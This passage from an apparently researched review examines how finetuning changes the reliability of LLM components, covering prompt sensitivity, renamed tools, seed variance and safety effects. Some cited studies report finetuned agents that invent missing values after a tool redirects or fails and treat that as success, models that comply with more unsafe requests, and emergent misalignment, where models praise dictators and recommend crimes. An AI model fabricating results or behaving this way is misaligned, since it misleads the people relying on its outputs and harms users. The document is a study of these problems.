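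This is weaker evidence about finetuning than the before-and-after experiment. Many instruct models were also trained on human preferences, and their developers chose the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate supervised finetuning. The measure also describes the calculation behind an answer, while an engineer who connects components needs to know how often the output itself changes. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, although the measure does rise as answers become less consistent.

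Most of the evidence that models remain sensitive to wording after instruction tuning concerns how much sensitivity is left. Sadrieh relies on earlier papers for this, including Cao and colleagues' *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). *On the Worst Prompt Performance* reports a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an instruction-tuned model. A gap that large is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model, but it doesn't show whether the base model was more or less sensitive to wording.

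Both conclusions can therefore be true. Instruction tuning may reduce a base model's sensitivity but leave a lot of it, and further training on one task may then remove much of the rest. Choi's results fit this account, because the models called "pretrained" in that experiment were already instruction-tuned. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, still scored more than twice as high with the best wording as with the worst, and narrow finetuning then removed about two thirds of its sensitivity. None of these studies tested the account directly by following one model from pretraining through instruction tuning to a single task with the same measure throughout.

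Researchers disagree on a narrower question, whether finetuning ties a model to the prompt it was trained with. In work on agents cited by Choi, Aissi and colleagues (2025) found that adapting a model to one prompt can make it worse with others. Results from Choi's second task suggest a milder version of this problem. In that task, the model decided whether a product matched a shopper's query, using English data from Amazon's Shopping Queries dataset (ESCI). Choi trained each copy of Qwen3-8B on one of two instructions, E1 or E10, and this time included both among the ten test instructions.

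Each copy did best with the instruction it was trained on. When the model generated answers freely, the copy trained on E1 gained 5.5 percentage points with E1 and an average of 1.1 points with the other nine instructions. The copy trained on E10 gained 3.1 points with E10 and an average of 1.2 with the others. Finetuning helped on average with unfamiliar wordings, but a programmer who edited the instruction after finetuning would have lost most of the benefit. The purchasing company should therefore store each component's training instruction with its weights and retest the component if either changes.

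### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose the correct site is Leeds, and the model replies "Leeds" to one instruction and "The site is Leeds" to another. A program that accepts only the single word will mark the second reply wrong, although the model chose the same site both times. A researcher could then mistake a change in the model's phrasing for a change in its judgment.

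Choi scored the same copies on the ESCI data in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote up to six tokens and a program checked whether they began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, a program calculated the probability of each label and chose the more likely one. Mean accuracy was almost the same, at about 66% before training and 67% after. Under free generation, instruction sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with E1 and 0.0171 with E10. Under forced choice, it fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with E1 and was almost unchanged with E10, at 0.0138.

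Badly formatted replies can't explain the difference, because 99.8% of the free replies began with a valid label. Choi concludes that how researchers obtain and score predictions can change their conclusion about robustness. The warning is sensible, but the differences here are very small. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which fits a test set of 600 pairs. If so, a change in sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 amounts to about one more pair judged differently. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this task.

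Including the training instructions in the test also affects the result. The copy trained on E1 scored far higher with E1 than with any other instruction, which raised its standard deviation. Across the other nine instructions, using scores averaged over the three seeds, the standard deviation under free generation fell from about 0.012 to 0.008. For the copy trained on E10, it rose from about 0.012 to 0.015 when E10 was left out. The ESCI experiment gives little evidence that finetuning an 8B model makes it generally more sensitive to unfamiliar instructions.

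Forced choice can also make a model look steadier than it will be in use. Sadrieh objects that a model passes as long as the right option stays slightly more likely than the others, even though the text it would write may change a great deal. Deployed models also usually don't receive a list of candidate answers. Sadrieh therefore scored generated text by its overlap with the reference answer, but this method is more open to the objection from Hua and colleagues.

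The right method depends on what the score is for. To test whether a model recognises relevant passages, an evaluator should try to remove differences in phrasing. But if the purchasing company's database accepts "Leeds" and rejects "The site is Leeds", the phrasing is part of the component's job, and a scorer that ignores it will overstate how well the system works. The company should score each component with the code that will read its output. The MS MARCO results need some care for the same reason, because Choi ranked passages by probabilities and never had the model write an answer.

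### Training on many wordings

A developer can train a component to be less sensitive to wording. The simplest method is to write several instructions for the same task and pair each training example with all of them. Ordinary supervised finetuning then trains the model to give the same answer under every instruction. With ten instructions, each pass through the data takes about ten times as many training steps.

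Sadrieh compared this method with three more elaborate ones on four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen3. The training data covered 48 datasets for tasks such as question answering and summarisation, each with human-written templates. The tests used 11 datasets for tasks absent from training. Sadrieh trained all the weights of the two small models (0.6B and 1B) but only low-rank adapters for the two 8B models.

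A consistency loss adds a direct penalty for answering differently. In the version that Sadrieh tested, called PPCL, training proceeds as follows. The developer puts one example into a batch under several wordings. For each wording, the model calculates its probabilities for the next token at every position of the correct answer, and the training program averages these into one distribution. It then compares each pair of distributions, p and q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

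JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2,

and adds the average divergence to the usual loss. Suppose that an answer is a single token, and that one wording gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 and "York" 0.1, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then about 0.06. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical, including when both favoured the wrong site, so the usual loss still has to teach the model which answer is correct.

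A contrastive loss works on the model's internal representations instead. In a method called CoIN, the training program takes the list of numbers that the model computes at the last token of an example and compares it with the list for the same example in another wording and with those for different examples. If s⁺ is the similarity to the reworded copy, s⁻ the similarity to a different example and τ a constant, the extra loss is

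−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ].

Minimising it pulls the two wordings of one example together and pushes different examples apart.

Sadrieh's own methods change how training combines the wordings. Each wording produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the proposed change to every weight, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In the 1B Llama model, at least two wordings proposed opposite changes to 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient to zero. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings propose 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5, ordinary averaging gives 0.13, while Prompt-TIES drops the −0.5 and gives 0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, sets a random part of each gradient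 to zero instead of the smallest part and scales up what remains.

Sadrieh judged these methods mainly by how much the score on each test example varied across templates, because scores for a whole dataset hide much of that variation. Sadrieh calculated the gap between the best and worst template for each example, averaged those gaps, and compared the result with the gap for the whole dataset. If template A succeeds only on half the examples and template B only on the other half, the dataset gap is zero, while the gap for each example is as large as it can be. On average, 54% of the per-example gap did not appear in the dataset gap, and on some tasks the figure exceeded 70%. This agrees with the Maryland finding that average accuracy conceals most of the change, and it means that a developer can't solve the problem by searching for one best prompt.

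Sadrieh counted only examples that a model could solve under at least one template, because an example that the model always gets wrong has no variation. On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE cut the variance per example nearly in half with little loss of accuracy. Plain training on many wordings gave the highest accuracy, but neither it nor the consistency and contrastive losses reliably reduced this variance.

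These results leave out the case that matters most to the purchasing company. The large reduction in variance occurred in models that Sadrieh fully finetuned, while companies that run several components on one shared model usually train adapters. The tests also used tasks the models had not been trained on, while a component should receive only the task it was trained for. Sadrieh found that the consistency loss made outputs agree on data similar to the training data but not on new tasks. That may be enough for an extractor that reads only purchase emails, although none of these studies tested the loss on one.

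The consistency loss has another weakness, even for a narrow task. During training, the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct tokens before it. In use, it sees its own earlier tokens, so an early difference between its answers to two wordings can grow until the records themselves differ. The loss never penalises this growth, so a developer who uses it to measure consistency will overestimate it, and a fair test has to let the model write the whole record.

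All of these methods also reword only the template around an example, not the example itself. A developer could apply the same idea to the emails by having a model paraphrase each one several times and training the extractor to return the same record for every version. The paraphrases would need careful checking, because one that drops the deadline or changes "at least ten chairs" to "ten chairs" would teach the extractor to ignore a difference that matters. Training on reworded prose also doesn't ensure that the component can handle renamed tools or changed schemas, which alter the names and formats it must use in its output.

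## What happens when the interface changes

A finetuned component learns its job through one interface. The purchasing company's tool-call writer, for example, was trained only on records with a field called "site" and a database command called "create_order". After training, the database vendor may rename the command in an upgrade, or a programmer may rename the field when editing the extractor's output format, which changes the next component's input. The job stays the same, and a person would only need to check the new documentation to keep doing it.

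General-purpose models usually handle small interface changes, as the Princeton agents did when tools returned data in altered formats. Finetuning on recorded tool use can make models less flexible, and standard tests don't detect this when they use the same names as the training data.

### Renaming the tools

Trajectory finetuning trains a model on recordings, usually of a stronger model working in a test environment. If the finetuned model then scores well in the same environment, it may have learned what each tool does, or only which commands to write. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIPE, a test designed to distinguish the two. It renames the actions but leaves the tasks, the effects of each action and the written descriptions unchanged.

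In one version, a synonym replaces each name, so "click" becomes "press". In the other, a meaningless symbol replaces it, and the agent has to find the right action from its description. If an agent scores s₀ with the original names, s₁ with synonyms and s₂ with symbols, the gap is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀.

Gu and colleagues ran PIPE in 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The environments include a simulated household (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop, in both collections) and SQL databases. They tested AgentLM and Agent-FLAN, published models trained on AgentBench trajectories. They also finetuned two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models on AgentGym trajectories so they could compare each model before and after finetuning.

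| Agent and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14B, WebShop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-14B, database | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| AgentLM-70B, database | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Agent-FLAN, WebShop | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN, database | 28.3 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld, before finetuning | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld, after finetuning | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
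| Qwen3-14B, WebShop, before finetuning | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, WebShop, after finetuning | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

Renaming did not make the tasks harder for every model. GPT-3.5, which had no such finetuning, improved from 46.0 on AgentBench's WebShop to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. But GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on the same tasks when it had to use symbols, so a collapse after renaming doesn't by itself prove that trajectory finetuning caused it. The paper also has no scores for the Llama 2 models AgentLM was built on.

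The Qwen3-14B results are better evidence because they compare the same model before and after finetuning. On ALFWorld, finetuning raised its score by 4.5 points with the original names. With new names, the finetuned model scored lower than the original model, by 5 points with synonyms and 9 with symbols. Each score comes from 200 tasks, so differences of four or five points could be chance, but the finetuned model's drop from 55 to 36 is too large for that. A developer who looked only at scores with the original names would have picked the model that did worse when the names changed.

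On WebShop, the same model kept nearly all of its gain. Other results fall in between. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, finetuning raised Gemma3-4B's score from 48.3 to 82.2. With new names it scored 53.0 and 51.2, compared with about 42 for the model before finetuning, so roughly a third of the gain survived. Trajectory finetuning evidently teaches some real skill along with the names, in proportions that vary by environment.

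Agent-FLAN's developers tried to separate learning a format from learning to reason, and its score did not fall in several environments. This is weak support for their method, because Agent-FLAN scored below 10 on web browsing and operating-system tasks to begin with, so those scores could not fall far. The database result is more convincing, but Agent-FLAN's WebShop score collapsed, as AgentLM's did. Gu and colleagues also point out that they did not test which part of the training design made the difference.

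It is hard to predict how much renaming commands will lower a model's score. AgentLM-70B lost most of its database score, while the 7B and 14B models from the same family lost nothing on those tasks. Testing the renamed commands on a smaller model would not have revealed the larger model's drop.

### Measuring which name an agent prefers

Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent prefers the old names when both are available. They listed every action twice, under its original name and a synonym, and let the agent use either. If it uses the original names oₖ times and the synonyms sₖ times on task k, its interface reliance over K tasks is

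IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1) ) ].

An IR of 1 means no overall preference. Suppose an agent uses original names seven times and synonyms once on one task, and uses each once on another. Adding 1 to each count to avoid division by zero gives ratios of 8/2 and 2/2, and their geometric mean gives an IR of 2. Using the geometric mean keeps one extreme task from dominating the result.

An agent may also favour whichever name comes first in the list. To cancel this out, the researchers ran all the tasks twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, and averaged the counts for each task before calculating IR. For example, an agent that makes six calls per task and always uses the first name listed would score 7 in the first run alone, as if it strongly preferred the original names. Over both runs, it averages three calls of each kind and scores 1.

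On AgentBench's ALFWorld tasks, IR was 15.5 for the middle-sized AgentLM and 9.9 for the 70B model. By comparison, it was 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for an untrained Qwen3-14B. In SciWorld, finetuning raised Gemma3-4B's score from 0.88 to 7.69.

But a low IR doesn't mean renaming is safe. AgentLM's scores on WebShop were close to 1, although its performance there collapsed when the old names were removed. An agent might use both names when it can see both and still fail when it has only the new one. It would also score 1 if it made no valid calls, because each ratio would be (0 + 1)/(0 + 1). The paper doesn't establish which happened. A developer who wants to know whether a component will still work under new names should therefore change the names and rerun the tasks.

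The result can also depend on when training stops. Gu and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data and tested it after each pass. On the database tasks, its ordinary score rose early in training while its scores with new names fell. The scores with new names later recovered, but they recovered less on operating-system tasks and still trailed the ordinary scores in SciWorld. So developers who keep the version with the best ordinary score may keep one that depends heavily on the old names.

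### Why agents repeat an invalid command

A model can learn to reproduce a recorded "click" by reading the list of actions, finding the one that selects an item, and copying its name. It can also learn to write "click" on any shopping page without reading the list. Both methods give the same output on the training data, so reading the list does not lower the loss.

Finetuned agents can keep using old command names after the interface changes them. In one WebShop run, the list of valid actions contained only "find" and "press", but the finetuned agent wrote "click". It received an error message with the instruction to use "press", then wrote "click" again. In ALFWorld, another agent kept writing "go to" after being told to use "navigate to". In the environments where this problem was worst, agents that had not been finetuned almost never used the old commands.

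Gu and colleagues think that agents memorise names when they have to learn many tools from limited data. Agents coped better on SQL tasks with a single action and thousands of examples than on ALFWorld and SciWorld, which have many actions. They suggest breaking long trajectories into simpler ones that each focus on one tool, but did not test this. The number of tools can't be the whole explanation, because AgentLM's performance on WebShop still collapsed with only two actions.

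### Changed results and redirected tools

Training on successful runs may also teach a model to ignore what its tools return. In a recording without errors, each reply shows that the last action worked, so the model never has to change its plan. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by supervised finetuning and another by reinforcement learning. Both learned to use 12 tools that look up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices.

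The researchers first changed the format of the tools' replies from JSON, a structured data format, to tables or plain text logs. Both copies still performed well. This is encouraging for the purchasing company, because its tool-call writer also has to read values produced by another component. A reformatted reply still contains the value the model has to use, whereas a renamed tool requires the model to write something different from what it was trained to write. However, the tools in the experiment ran ordinary code, and a finetuned extractor may change its output in less regular ways.

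Redirection caused much more trouble. In this test, the first tool returned a message saying it was obsolete and naming a replacement. The copy trained by supervised finetuning often treated this message as a successful result, made up the missing value and continued. After 800 training steps, this copy lost 45.3 percentage points of accuracy under redirection, compared with 8.5 for the original model, which started with lower accuracy. The copy trained by reinforcement learning usually switched to the new tool. In a larger system, an invented value is worse than an error message because the next component may accept it as real.

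Both copies, including the one trained by reinforcement learning, got worse at handling empty replies as training went on and did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which two tools had to run. When a necessary tool failed and had no alternative, the copy trained by reinforcement learning usually noted the failure but invented an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed on the assumption that every task had an answer.

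They then added disturbances to about 30% of the supervised training data, such as redirections, fatal errors and reworded tool descriptions, along with the correct response to each. The loss from redirection fell from 45.3 points to 5.3, and the model declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. Supervised finetuning also worked well once the data included disturbances, which suggests that the two copies had differed partly because of what their training included.

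Training on one kind of disturbance mostly helped models handle that same kind. A model trained only on unexpected feedback lost 3.2 points under redirection but declined only 1.7% of the impossible tasks. One trained only on fatal errors declined 99.2% of them but lost 36.5 points under redirection. Lv and colleagues did not use the test set's specific variations to generate the training disturbances, but they name tool redirection as an example of the feedback they added. The improvement on redirection is therefore weak evidence of how models would handle entirely different surprises.

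### Training on equivalent interfaces

Developers can't list every future change, so they might instead train a model to act the same way whenever two interfaces offer equivalent tools. The consistency loss that Sadrieh tested compares the probabilities of the same answer tokens under different wordings. That doesn't work when names in the interface change, because the correct answer then contains different tokens. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) avoids this problem with Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which compares the probabilities of actions.

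A program replaces every tool and argument name with a neutral one, so that create_order(item, site) becomes function_01(arg_01, arg_02). The descriptions stay the same. The program then makes a second version of each training example with new numbers and a new order, and adds a worse copy of every tool, such as one marked deprecated or slower. Because the program makes these changes itself, it can record which tools correspond.

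At each decision, the model either calls a tool or replies without one. The training program reads the probability of each choice under both versions and adds two penalties to the usual loss:

L = L_task + λ₁ KL_rescore + λ₂ KL_rollout.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], where p is the model's distribution over actions a under the changed interface and q is its distribution under the neutral one. Suppose the model gives the right tool a probability of 0.9 and another tool 0.1 under the neutral interface, but 0.6 and 0.4 under the changed one. The penalty is then about 0.31. The program holds q fixed so that training moves p towards q.

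The two penalties differ in the text that precedes each decision. For KL_rescore, the program takes one response, swaps the tool names in it and compares the decisions with the reasoning unchanged. For KL_rollout, the model writes several new responses under each interface and the program compares the averages, so the reasoning can change when the second interface contains extra tools. In use, a translation layer gives the model neutral names and converts its calls back to the real ones.

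Tajdini and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning and tested them on 2,501 tasks from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. They applied 13 types of change left out of training, including typos, distractor tools and cases where a more expensive or slower tool now had the familiar name. Each score under change reported below is an average across three groups of tests.

| Training | Names the model sees | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
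|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 63.7% | 33.9% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Original | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Neutral | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Varied interfaces | Neutral | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied interfaces with CIPR's penalties | Neutral | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the smaller model's scores but slightly widened the gap between familiar and changed interfaces, from 29.8 to 32.7 points. CIPR reduced the gap to 18.8. Most of that improvement came from the neutral names and varied training data. The penalties added 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. Each setting had only one training run, so gains this small might not appear in a second run.

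One of the three groups of tests is also debatable. The requests in those tasks include no preference between a cheap tool and an expensive equivalent, but the scorer marks the expensive one wrong. A user might well prefer the cheap one, but choosing the expensive one isn't clearly a failure to understand the interface.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.3 with CIPR and 66.7 with ordinary reinforcement learning. The CIPR version also scored lower when the interface changed. On RoTBench, which corrupts tool and parameter names, the same model was right 39.7% of the time with CIPR and 49.0% when trained on varied interfaces alone, both using neutral names. These experiments support varied training data more strongly than the consistency penalties.

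CIPR repaired the WebShop failure that Gu and colleagues found. Replacing the action names with synonyms reduced AgentLM-7B's score from 78.9 to 5.5. After further training with a version of CIPR, the model scored 76.0 with the same synonyms. But it scored zero when the researchers swapped the two action names, so that each suggested the other action. The translation layer prevents this by hiding misleading names from the model.

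The untrained AgentLM-7B also scored 75.7 with the translation layer, so most of the recovery in that case needed no finetuning. This is hard to reconcile with PIPE, where meaningless symbols reduced the same model's score to 2.4. The layer may have let some old commands through, or the neutral names may have been easier to use than Gu and colleagues' symbols. Tajdini and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

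When a vendor only renames a command, the purchasing company can adapt with little work. It can keep showing the old name to the model that writes tool calls and have ordinary code convert each call to the new name. The code can also convert renamed fields, as long as each old name matches exactly one new name and the meaning hasn't changed.

CIPR also barely reduces errors in the arguments, because its penalties cover only the choice of tool. With CIPR, Qwen3.5-4B still got the arguments wrong 11.6% of the time when it picked the right tool, compared with 12.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A wrong quantity or site would pass through the translation layer unchanged.

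### When tools are merged or divided

An upgrade can also change how work is divided among tools. A vendor might merge "create_order", "amend_order" and "cancel_order" into a single "orders" tool with an argument for the operation, or require one call to open an order, another for each field and a last one to confirm it. Liu, Tan and colleagues compared such designs in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (September 2026). They rewrote the tools for 2,748 tasks into as many as 32 schemas and used a program to check that each could produce the same actions and final results as the original. They ran nine open models on all the schemas and two closed models on a representative set of 13.

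Most models handled new names well if the descriptions remained. Replacing names with meaningless strings cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27% but changed every other open model's by at most three points. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered the open models' success rates by a median of 19 points. Most of the older models did worst when one action needed several dependent calls. The two closed models were also affected, each varying by 32 points across equivalent schemas. Renaming tests such as PIPE therefore cover a relatively mild kind of change, at least for models without trajectory finetuning.

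The software around the model also affects how often it succeeds. In the main experiment, where models could read an error message and try again, merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by only one point. On BFCL, where the researchers allowed no retries, its accuracy fell from 73% to 6%. The tests differed in other ways, so retries may not explain the whole gap. In some failures, the model chose the correct action but wrote the call in the old form. When the software accepted and translated such calls, Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate with fully merged tools rose by 69 points. Checking calls against the schema at run time can catch these errors before the calls execute.

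Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Test schema | Before training | Supervised, original only | Supervised, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All tools in a domain merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
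| One merged tool per class, whole catalogue | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Open, write and confirm an action | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Look up methods before calling them | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

More training on the original schema did little for the hardest schemas, and supervised finetuning on it sometimes made the model worse at others. Training on a mixture of schemas fixed performance on the difficult ones it included. Reinforcement learning on the mixture did not lower success on any of the 12 schemas compared, while supervised finetuning on it lowered success on the original schema by eight points. For some schemas, changing the prompt also worked. Adding one sentence, which told the model to look up the methods first, raised success on one schema by 45 points without training.

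Some of the gains carried over to tasks and schemas outside the training data. Models trained with either method kept part of their improvement in four held-out domains. In a separate supervised experiment, the model also handled new combinations and close variants of the changes it had trained on, such as a tool divided into finer numerical ranges than it had seen before. But the gains did not carry over to new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks, the model trained by reinforcement learning improved by an average of 3 points on the trained types of schema and 0.3 on the others.

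CIPR's gains on changes outside its training data are compatible with this finding. Its training examples included worse copies of tools, some marked as slower, and its largest gains came when the test included a slower or costlier tool. The test's wording and construction were new, but the model had already been trained to tell similar tools apart by their descriptions. When Tajdini and colleagues removed the worse copies from training, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the test version with requests for the cheaper or faster tool fell from 53.6% to 48.1%. They did not test merged tools or actions spread over several calls.

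The purchasing company therefore has to test each substantially new interface on complete tasks. Qwen3-4B followed the open, write and confirm procedure in 97% of single-action tests but completed only 28% of the full tasks that used it. Liu and colleagues found that ranking the schemas on about 100 tasks from the system's own workload gave much the same order as ranking them on all 2,748, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with only 0.57 for 36 single-action tests. After reinforcement learning on the mixture, the model passed nearly all the single-action tests on the existing benchmarks, but its success on their full tasks barely improved.

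## Differences between training runs and effects outside the task

Retraining one model can change the purchasing company's system even if every interface stays the same. For instance, an extractor retrained on last month's emails may handle ordinary emails differently than before. Finetuning can also change how a model responds to inputs unrelated to its job, and a test set of purchase emails won't reveal that.

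### The same data with a different seed

The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), it affects the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. In a low-rank adapter, which adds the matrix product BA to a layer's weights W, A starts with random values, so two seeds give two starting points. Researchers rarely compare several seeds because finetuning large models is expensive.

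Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measured the effect in two ways. They trained several copies of a model with different seeds and calculated the standard deviation of the copies' scores, which they call the variance. They then took each pair of copies, A and B, and counted the share of the N test inputs on which both gave the same answer:

CON = (1/N) Σ 1[yₜᴬ = yₜᴮ].

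The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A stricter version counts only the inputs that both copies got right.

Zhou and colleagues finetuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model much smaller than current ones, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Nearly all of the tasks require choosing one label from a short list.

| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Two copies agree | Both copies right |
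|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.2 | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| MultiRC (is this answer to a question correct?) | 79.0% | 12.2 | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| COPA (choose the likelier cause or effect) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% | 57.0% |

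On BoolQ, accuracy barely changed between seeds, but two copies trained with different seeds gave different answers to about one question in 20. Each copy was wrong on about 15% of the questions, and both were wrong on about 12%, so they shared most of their mistakes.

The large standard deviations probably come from a few copies that score far below the rest. Four copies at 85% and one at 55%, for example, would give almost exactly MultiRC's mean and standard deviation. If so, a developer who trains one copy will usually get a good one and occasionally a very bad one. More training data helped somewhat, but the correlation between training set size and agreement was only 0.41.

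Equal accuracy tells a developer little about which inputs two copies get wrong. Suppose the purchasing company trains two copies of its extractor, and each gets 95 of 100 emails right:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Some shared errors | 92 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| No shared errors | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the middle row, replacing A with B causes failures on three emails that A handled correctly. A rule written to send A's five problem emails to a person would catch only two of B's errors.

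If two copies each have accuracy a, both must be right on at least 2a − 1 of the inputs, which is 90% for the copies in the table. One of Zhou and colleagues' results breaks this limit. They cite MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, as a task where accuracy is stable but individual answers are not. They report a mean accuracy of 90.3%, with both copies right on only 52.3% of the inputs. At that accuracy, both copies must be right on at least about 81%, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

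### Seeds and larger models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar pattern in much newer models. They trained adapters to make models with 21 to 36 billion weights reason in Greek. After comparing training sets for several weeks, they retrained one configuration with three seeds and changed nothing else. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

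The seed also affected the output format. Each prompt specified a final answer on its own line, and the three copies omitted that line in 10%, 41% and 3% of replies. If ordinary code reads that line, the second copy would be almost useless as a component, although its score is only about eight points lower. All three copies reasoned in Greek, so the most consistent behaviour in the training examples survived a change of seed. Reinforcement learning later cut missing answer lines from 24% to 2.5% in one of the released models, which suggests that developers can train this defect away.

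These results make small improvements hard to establish. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the difference a researcher hopes to detect, then a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success needs about

n = 2 [ (1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ ]²

training runs of each version. With σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. Their estimate of σ comes from only three runs, so these numbers are rough, but they are a further reason for caution about the smaller differences that Choi and Tajdini and colleagues found.

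Differences between training runs affect a company that uses one copy only when it retrains, because a stored copy keeps its weights. The company can train several copies, keep the best and test that one on fresh emails. When it replaces the copy, it should compare the old and new answers email by email and then rerun the downstream components.

The seed can also change how much finetuning weakens a model's safety training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) finetuned two small models on ordinary questions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. In every combination of model and dataset, the finetuned model fulfilled a larger share of 440 unsafe requests than the original had. After four passes through one dataset, Llama-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.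 This was their most extreme case, and random sampling of the replies apparently added to the gap.

When Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on its own answers to the same questions, the harm was much smaller. The harm therefore seems to come more from the new content than from the finetuning process itself. This is a concern for the purchasing company, because its training records look nothing like the model's usual replies.

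### Emergent misalignment

The models that Fraser and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a finetuned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

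Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical in the two datasets, but the apparent intent of the person who wrote the answer differed, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and is still reasonably coherent. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and did not reproduce the effect of the framing. Copies trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2%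 of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the security-course version. The security-course control is important to the original argument, but it evidently doesn't work for every model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad advice, flawed code and similar material, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate is r before finetuning and r′ after it, the shift is

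Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 40% is a shift of 0.25.

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no shift, which is reassuring for a company with clean data. But Fraser and colleagues found that harmless data made models less safe every time. The two teams used different models, data and training settings, and no experiment has yet shown which of these differences explains the discrepancy.

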